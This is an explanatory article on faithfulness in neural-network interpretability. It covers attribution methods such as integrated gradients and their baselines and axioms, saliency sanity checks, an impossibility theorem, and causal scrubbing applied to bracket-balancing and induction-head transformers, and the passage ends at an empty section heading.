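# Faithfulness constraints in interpretability: how to keep an explanation from inventing structure the model lacks

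## What it means for an explanation to invent structure

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers the network stores and computes, and tries to describe the procedure that leads from input to output. The description may be a score for each part, a sub-network cut out of the whole, or a simpler network that stands in for the original. Each implies a procedure, and "faithfulness" means how well that procedure matches the one the network follows. An explanation invents structure when the steps it describes lead to the right output but the network doesn't take them.

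*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) points out that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a model. If they have a copy of it, they have every number in it and can recompute every step. But they can't read a principle off billions of multiplications, so an explanation has to simplify, and in simplifying, the explainer can add steps that the model doesn't perform.

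### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that then stay fixed. For each input, the network computes other numbers, called activations. It does this in layers, and each layer computes new activations from those of the previous layer.

Most of the networks in what follows are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a running list of numbers known as the residual stream. A layer doesn't overwrite this list. It adds to it, twice:

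h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The attention step uses several attention heads in parallel, each of which carries information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

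Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. (The sum leaves out a rescaling step that real transformers also have.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this additive view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers divide the model's work into contributions from single parts. But a list of contributions doesn't show which ones mattered, because a later head may have cancelled an earlier head's contribution or made no use of it.

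To find out, researchers use ablation, which means removing a part of the network, wholly or partly, or replacing its value with another, and seeing how the output changes. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and researchers commonly measure changes in it with cross-entropy loss or KL divergence. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. The small language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has a loss of 2.71, the same as a model that always gave the right token a probability of about one in fifteen. KL divergence compares the original model's predictions with the altered model's. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original model's probability for a token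 and q is the altered model's, and it is zero when the two models' predictions are identical.

An altered model may predict a text as well as the original on average but make its errors in different places. Its cross-entropy would then be about the same as the original's, but the KL divergence between the two models would show the difference. Neither measure shows how a model arrives at its predictions.

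### Same answer, different method

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One loops through the numbers and keeps a running total, while the other computes n(n+1)/2. They give the same answer for every positive whole number n, so testing them on such numbers can't tell them apart.

A loop that adds the integers from 1 to n and the formula n(n+1)/2 give the same answers, but they can't be changed in the same ways. For n = 10, both give 55. Skipping the loop's pass for 7 lowers its answer to 48, but the formula has no part that handles the 7, so there is nothing to skip. Deleting the "+1" from the formula lowers every answer by n/2, and no single pass can be removed from the loop to get the same result for every n.

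The loop and the formula also give different results on inputs outside the tested range. For n = −3, the loop never starts and returns 0, while the formula returns 3. For n = 2.5, a loop that stops once its counter passes n returns 3, while the formula returns 4.375. Someone who used the formula to explain the loop would have been right about everything they had checked, but their explanation would fail once they changed the program or tried inputs outside that range.

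Trained networks can learn methods that people would not guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. If someone explained such a network by saying that it adds the numbers and subtracts twelve when the total is too big, they would describe its outputs correctly but be wrong about how it computes them.

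### Three senses of faithfulness

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if, when run, it gives the same outputs as the model on the inputs tested. It is mechanistically faithful if it gets those outputs by the same intermediate steps as the model. Parameter faithfulness applies only to explanations that split the model's weights into pieces, and it means that the pieces add up to the actual weights.

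The requirement that an explanation do more than match a model's outputs predates the current terminology. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) credits Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with requiring that an interpretation also reflect the model's internal decision process. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the most explicit definition, under the term "explanatory faithfulness". By this definition, an explanation must predict the activations at each layer as well as the output, and it is faithful to the extent that the predicted activations closely match the model's own over a stated range of inputs. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and any claim of it is relative to the inputs on which it was checked.

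Checking that two procedures agree at the end of every layer also leaves a gap, because they can still differ inside a layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that the borders between layers are not guaranteed to coincide with the natural units of a computation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead define mechanistic faithfulness through ablation. On a given input, any selection of pieces that includes the important ones must be enough to reproduce the output. "Faithfulness" therefore refers to at least two different tests, and the wider literature has many more, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). That paper finds that existing comparisons document how the criteria disagree, but not what would justify choosing one over another for a given use. Calling a method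 "faithful" without specifying the criterion is therefore not very informative.

The three senses are related but not equivalent. If the pieces of a network sum to its weights, running them all together is the same as running the network, so the behaviour must match. The reverse does not hold, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Pieces with the correct sum may still misrepresent the network's mechanisms. A weight of 5 is also 1,000 minus 995, and a decomposition could list those two numbers as separate pieces even though the network does not use either separately. Any mechanistically faithful account must match the network's outputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues state explicitly that this is not enough.

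### Predicting and editing

Behavioural faithfulness is enough for some purposes, such as predicting a model's answers on familiar inputs with less compute, where it doesn't matter how the predictor works. But Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Both uses apply the explanation in conditions where no one has tested it.

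Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show that a model's behaviour on familiar inputs may not reveal which rule it follows. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, choosing training strings that fitted two rules equally well: "as many closing brackets as opening ones" and "every bracket properly nested". All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those used in training. The researchers then tested them on strings like "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few one-layer models relied only on the first bracket. On the familiar strings, either rule would have been a behaviourally faithful explanation of any of these models.

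Simplified copies of a model can also misrepresent it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets, then compressed the vectors that determine which positions an attention head draws on. With as few as four dimensions left, the compressed copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns the original stayed almost perfect but the copy was less accurate, so someone studying only the copy would have underestimated the model. Another simplification, which made the head draw on exactly one position at a time, would have led them to overestimate it, because that copy did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

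The same bracket experiment also provides evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, and models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet when the researchers ablated the heads, some kinds turned out to suppress the rule. The natural interpretation, that those heads carry out the nesting rule, was causally false, even though their presence predicted that a model would apply it. So prediction doesn't strictly need mechanistic faithfulness. It can rest on a correlation, which the researchers could check here across a large population of models trained on a single small task. Someone with only one large model can't make that check.

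Errors in an explanation matter more when someone uses it to edit the model. Deleting a head that suppressed the nesting rule, in the hope of weakening the rule, would have strengthened it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that when an explanation substitutes something with a different mathematical form for the network, it is hard to know which of the network's weights to change. Someone using the formula would have the same difficulty changing the 7.

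### Four ways in

Computation that belongs to the explanation and not to the model can enter by four routes.

- The analyst chooses a baseline. To score how much some part of an input contributed, one has to compare the input with a version that lacks the part, and what "lacking" means (a black patch in an image, say, or an average value) is the analyst's decision, which then shapes the score.
- The analyst selects parts that happen to give the right answer. A sub-network may compute a vastly different function from the full model and coincide with it only at the input tested, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns.
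- A trained stand-in has capacity to spare. Its weights are its own, and training can fill them with shortcuts that the model lacks: in a toy case by Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the stand-in memorises one often-repeated input that the model treats like any other.
- The mapping between model and explanation is too flexible. To claim that a network carries out some algorithm, one must say which activations correspond to which of its steps, and a sufficiently free rule of translation can do the algorithm's work itself.

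Many conflicting explanations can fit the same network, which is easiest to see when the network is small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different sub-networks that each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and 159 perfect ways to map the network onto one or the other of two rival algorithms. At most a few of these can describe what the network really does, and the standard criteria gave the researchers no way to choose among them.

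### Incomplete and long-winded explanations

Many of the faults people find in explanations of neural networks, such as incompleteness and excessive length, are compatible with faithfulness. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the field's main limitations. For example, an analysis may correctly identify one MLP as a place where the model retrieves facts about Paris but miss the other routes by which the same facts reach the output. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, as Braun and colleagues remark, but it is longer than it needs to be, and each neuron it describes contributes to several unrelated functions.

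Gauderis and colleagues measure faithfulness and complexity separately. Faithfulness is measured by the information needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model, and complexity by the explanation's length. They propose looking for the shortest explanation whose error stays under a limit fixed in advance. Olah also keeps faithfulness apart from simplicity. The distinction matters in practice because researchers can extend an incomplete explanation or shorten a long one and keep what was true in it, but they have to remove an invented step along with any conclusions drawn from it.

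It is not always clear whether an explanation is incomplete or false. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the possibility that, on some input, two parts of a network push the output in opposite directions and cancel exactly. Removing both parts would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it. An explanation that omits both still gives the right output for that input, and it is only incomplete if we present it as a partial list of what the network does. If we present it as everything the network uses on that input, it is false, and it will fail on the first input where only one of the two parts is active.

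## Attribution scores and the choice of baseline and path, from 2017

An attribution method explains a single output of a network by giving each part of the input a score. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and a picture of the scores (a saliency map) should show which pixels led to the label. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens. People read the scores as an account of what the network relied on, though the scores don't show the steps of its computation. In many methods, the scores depend partly on the analyst's choice of a baseline and a path from it to the input.

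### Gradients and saturation

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number moves slightly and the rest stay put. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises f by 1.

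Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of the i-th input number is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the route covered. In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second. Its average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1.

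The scores always add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property with the name completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output partway along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and each term on the right into one of the scores.

In their proof of completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample in analysis, rises continuously although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so its score would be 0 instead of matching the rise. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions of bounded steepness that have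 a gradient at almost every point of the path.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate it to within 5%, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. They advised developers to check the total and add steps if it was off. This check matters more when there are few steps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports using 16 on Llama and Mistral language models, as a compromise with GPU memory.

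### What completeness leaves free

For f = x1·x2 with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores must sum to 1. The gradient for x1 is x2, and the gradient for x2 is x1. On the straight path, both inputs equal α as α goes from 0 to 1, so each score is the integral of α over that range, which is 1/2.

If the path goes through (1,0) instead, x1 rises while x2 is still 0, so x1's gradient is 0 and its score is 0. Then x2 rises while x1 is already 1, so x2's score is 1. These scores are just as complete, and a path through (0,1) reverses them. A network that multiplies two numbers doesn't raise one before the other. The order, and therefore the difference in credit, comes from the path.

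Lerma and Lucas give a neat picture of this. Draw the path in the unit square, with x1 running across and x2 running up. The score of x1 is the area under the path and that of x2 is the area above it. Monotone paths, along which each input only rises or only falls, can divide the square in any proportion, and the two areas still total 1. (Monotone paths through a network's weights come up later, with methods that split the weights into pieces.)

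One way to avoid favouring an order is to switch the inputs one at a time from baseline to final value, in every possible order, and average the results. This gives the Shapley value, which the popular method SHAP approximates. It matches the straight path's scores for x1·x2 but not for min(x1, x2). With baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), x1 is the smaller number all along the straight path and gets the full score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

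### Axioms for the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path with axioms, conditions that any good attribution method should meet. They argued in two steps. Path methods, they said, are the only ones that satisfy completeness together with the following three conditions:

- An input that the function ignores gets a score of 0.
- If a network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).
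- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores (implementation invariance).

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claimed that the straight path from the baseline to the input is the only one that preserves symmetry. Symmetry here means that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values and equal baselines.

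Neither step holds as stated. The first borrows a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) observes that networks have no such restriction. Without it, some paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. To exclude them, the paper adds an axiom that no score may be negative if no input lowers the output on the way from the baseline. Even then, the result covers averages over many monotone paths as well as single paths.

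The second step fails because symmetry constrains the path only where two inputs have the same value and the same baseline. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. Their path is artificial, but *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves symmetry for a practical method whose path adapts to the network.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the claim. They showed that, among monotone path methods, only the straight path both preserves symmetry and gives scores that don't depend on units, such as whether a temperature is in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Independence from units lets one rescale any baseline to all zeros and any input to all ones. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, so the path must change them all at the same rate. Independence from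 units makes sense for temperatures, but it's less obvious why one would require it for a single pixel.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other results derive integrated gradients from different axioms. One starts from products of powers. Suppose the function raises the first input's difference from its baseline to the 100th power and multiplies the result by the second input's difference. If both differences are 2, integrated gradients gives the first input 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, and they treat the axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients suits the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that every such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is correct about the class but overstated about the path, because some of the 2023 theorems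 derive the straight path without assuming any path.

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function by different steps, so a score that satisfies it can't show which steps a network takes. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this property because training may produce either of two sets of weights with identical behaviour, and they didn't want the explanation to depend on which. They also say that they haven't addressed the logic the network uses.

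### What the baseline adds

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is then 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit whatever the network does with them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the bird's feathers would score 0 even if the network relied on them.

Other baselines add other information to the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's output is near zero, but they warn that it must also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photo of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. With that photo as the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope image. Later researchers have averaged attributions over a black baseline and a white one, or over training images, but they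 still have to choose which baselines to average.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. No real word has that embedding. They justified the choice by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way. Methods that delete or replace words fail the training requirement if the model has never seen such text, and its reaction to that text may have little to do with how it handles ordinary sentences.

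Attempts to measure the quality of attributions have the same problem. *ICE* (2026) compares attributions from gradients and from attention in seven language models and six languages, and finds that the result depends on how the test alters the text, as well as on the model and language. On LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4% for faithfulness and attention scored 59.6%, while on Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher than gradients, at 82.7% to 80.4%. One version of LFM2 had high scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another but near-random scores on sentiment. A ranking of attribution methods based on one model and one way of deleting words therefore may not hold for others.

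### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photos. They replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, from the output down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In a separate test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

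Guided Backprop, which sends gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones at each ReLU, produced maps that barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's coarser map of important regions, barely changed either. Plain gradients and GradCAM alone did change, so they passed. The maps that barely changed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network.

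With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. The outline remained because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so the bird is still visible even when the gradients are random.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already disputed an earlier paper by the same group. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported a rank correlation near 1 between integrated-gradients maps from trained and randomised networks on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black and score 0 in any network, which alone raises the correlation. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation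 was about 0.4, roughly the same as between two maps made by multiplying one image by unrelated sets of random numbers. When they also kept the signs of the scores, which the earlier analysis had dropped, it fell to 0. They added that this didn't show that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so correct maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight it. They built images from two photos, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photo determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for a random one, so Guided Backprop passed the sanity check.

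Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Pure noise does extremely well on the test because two noisy maps never resemble each other, which favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's score, but that comparison has its own baseline problem because it relies on blurring.

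If a map stays the same after full randomisation, that is still a bad sign on an ordinary task, but a change in the map is only weak evidence for the method. Researchers now use the test more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps it but drops one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and reports that maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers were randomised. Researchers later used randomised networks to test sparse autoencoders too.

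### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to guess what would happen if a feature changed a little. One study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than random guessing, under these conditions:

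- The method is complete and linear. "Linear" has its own meaning here: when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score must be what its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

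Suppose someone wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, say rising and falling, from the scores alone. Call the test's worst-case success rates on the two kinds its specificity and sensitivity. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1.

For example, let a(x) = x, and let b(x) = 3x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − x after that. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises a and lowers b. The score depends only on the function's values at the baseline and the input, which don't determine its slope at the input.

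This is a worst case over all models in the class, and real training might not produce the models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They measured how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

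Completeness still holds despite the theorem, so the scores correctly divide the change in output from the baseline, along the chosen path. For linear models, the scores also reveal the local behaviour. The gradient, which isn't complete, reliably detects whether a model responds to a small enough change. Another option is to run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%.

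*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to feature rankings. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, and no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

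## Causal scrubbing: testing a hypothesis by resampling, from 2022

By 2022, researchers in mechanistic interpretability were regularly making claims about the steps between a network's input and output, which attribution scores don't describe. They might claim, for instance, that one attention head checks a condition and another copies the result, but each team designed its own experiments to test its claims. *Causal Scrubbing*, published that year by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed one procedure for testing nearly all of them. A claim about how a network works implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. If a head only checks whether a string starts with an opening bracket, its activation on one such string should work just as well on any other. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that a hypothesis permits, at random and at the same time, and measures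 how well the network still performs.

### The hypothesis and the swaps

The researcher first picks a dataset and a number to explain, usually the network's average loss on that dataset. The hypothesis then has three parts:

- A graph G of the network's computation, in which each node computes a value from the nodes that feed it. Researchers may redraw this graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it gives the same output as the original on every possible input.
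- A simpler graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether the first number in the input is greater than 3.
- A mapping c from each node of I to a node of G. If one node feeds another in I, their counterparts must be linked in the same way in G.

The mapping only pairs nodes in I with nodes in G. Unlike the learned mappings of later methods, it has no rule for translating an activation into a value. A node in G without a counterpart in I counts as unimportant.

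Two kinds of swap follow from this. If a node's counterpart checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its activation on the input (5, 6, 7) may give way to its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs pass the check. An unimportant node may take its activation from any input at all. The algorithm combines these swaps recursively, starting from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
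2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a new input on which the node's counterpart in I has the same value as on the reference input. Then repeat the procedure for that node, with the new input as its reference, until it reaches the network's input.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw a single random input and use their activations on it.
4. Compute the current node from these activations. At the output, record the loss against the correct answer for the original reference input.

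Each route through the network therefore gets its own input, as if the graph were a tree with a separate input at the end of every branch. Testing one hypothesis in Redwood Research's experiments involved mixing up to 51 inputs in a single run. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proves that this procedure is as random as it can be while the values arriving at each node of the interpretation keep the same joint distribution as in an ordinary run. Within that limit, the algorithm destroys every correlation that the hypothesis doesn't mention.

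The result is a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its average loss with the swaps, and L_random is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not change the average loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a network receives two bits, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Node A passes on x1, node B passes on x2, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. Someone proposes that only x1 matters, so their interpretation has a counterpart for A but none for B.

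Scrubbing keeps x1 and redraws x2. When x1 is 0, which happens half the time, the output is 0 whatever x2 is. When x1 is 1, the output stays the same only if the new x2 equals the old one, which happens in half of those cases. The output therefore stays the same in 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of cases.

If both bits are redrawn, the old and new outputs still agree by chance with probability 5/8, because both are 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 and both are 0 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Using agreement instead of loss, the hypothesis recovers (3/4 − 5/8) / (1 − 5/8), or one third, of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That seems a fair score for a hypothesis that includes one of the two inputs.

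### Why resample

Before 2022, researchers mostly ablated a part of a network by setting its activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Redwood Research argues that neither method tests what people mean when they call a part unimportant, which is that its activation carries no information about the current input that the task needs. They rarely mean that the network would work with any number in its place, since a huge number would break almost any network. Resampling removes the information about the current input and keeps the activation otherwise typical.

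Suppose the two-bit network computes its output as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Setting x2 to zero makes the output 0 every time, so x1 appears to have no effect either. When x1 is 1, setting x2 to its average of 1/2 gives an output of 1/2, which the network never produces on a real input.

Deleting a part can also hide its importance. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with parts randomly switched off, so that it learned to use a backup module whenever the main one was off. Zeroing the main module activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and the main module looks useless. Resampling instead replaces the main module's output with misleading values, and performance drops. They concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

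Resampling has a milder form of the same problem. Each substituted activation is realistic on its own, but a combination taken from several inputs may never occur in normal use. Chan and colleagues wanted the mixed inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", though they weren't sure which correlations they needed to preserve. This is one reason the unimportant nodes feeding the same node share a single random input.

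### Balancing brackets

The team first applied the method to a small three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They had already analyzed this network by hand and thought they knew its algorithm. It checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets (the count test) and that, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones (the horizon test). They attributed the count test to two attention heads and the horizon test to a third.

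The network's loss was 0.0003, and shuffling its answers raised the loss to 4.30. The initial hypothesis recovered 88% of this gap. A plot of the heads' contributions had suggested that the counting heads also reacted to strings that begin with a closing bracket. When the researchers added that check to the hypothesis, the score rose to 93%. They could not have inferred from the 88% alone that something was missing, because the incomplete check and the fuller one agree on most strings.

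They then made the hypothesis more specific by proposing that the counting heads rely on a head in the first layer, which records the proportion of opening brackets. This version scored 88%. But replacing that head's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so only the four-point difference is evidence for the head's role.

The horizon test was harder to explain. The researchers proposed that the third head reads a separate pass or fail at each position in the string, which let them take each position's activations from a different string. This hypothesis scored 77%. A single false fail among up to 40 positions was enough to make the head output "unbalanced", so small errors in the hypothesis had large effects. Part of the error came from the first-layer head, which attends mostly to later brackets but also slightly to earlier ones. Adjusting the proportion to account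 for this raised the score to 84%. A hypothesis that combined all the detailed claims about both tests scored 72%, and the scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly.

The 72% makes the hypothesis look better than it is, because shuffling the answers of a very confident network produces a much higher loss than ignoring the input does. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed network. By the formula above, that classifier would recover 87%. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes, and they warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction. It is useful for ranking hypotheses about the same network on the same data, but a high percentage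 doesn't show that a hypothesis is good.

### Induction heads

The other study concerned induction, a simple way of continuing a text. If "Marie Curie" has appeared earlier and the latest word is "Marie", the network predicts "Curie". Researchers had described attention heads that do this. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from where they match. In the standard account, the query is the current token and the value is the token to be copied. The key is the token before each position, which a head in the previous layer copies there.

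Chan and colleagues tested this on a language model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, using text where induction tends to help. Giving its two induction heads input from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The study counts that 0.053 difference as 100%, so its scores aren't comparable with those for brackets.

The standard account recovered 35%. The table shows how much each version recovered when the researchers scrubbed the query, key or value alone, or all three together.

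| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also covers special cases in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

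The low score for the query suggested that the hypothesis left out some of the information the query uses. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads had evidently learned to use the changed representation. Adding this to the hypothesis brought the total score to 62%. The researchers then guessed that the induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage, and including the last three tokens raised the score to 76%.

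Three of the first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaged over many texts, this pattern looks like weak, scattered attention, so the previous hypotheses had misdescribed it. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed gave a score of 91%, but left what they do almost entirely unexplained. Chan and colleagues preferred the more specific claim that the three heads behave as if they attended only to the current token, although it scored lower. The final version added exceptions for cases such as curly quotation marks and the word "a", after which the previous-token head often attends elsewhere.

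This is the best case for causal scrubbing as a working tool. The scores exposed gaps in a widely accepted account, and the separate tests of query, key and value showed where to look for them. However, when the team described the first experiment to some of the people behind that account, those people guessed roughly how low the score would be, so they already knew that the simple account was incomplete.

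### What a pass shows

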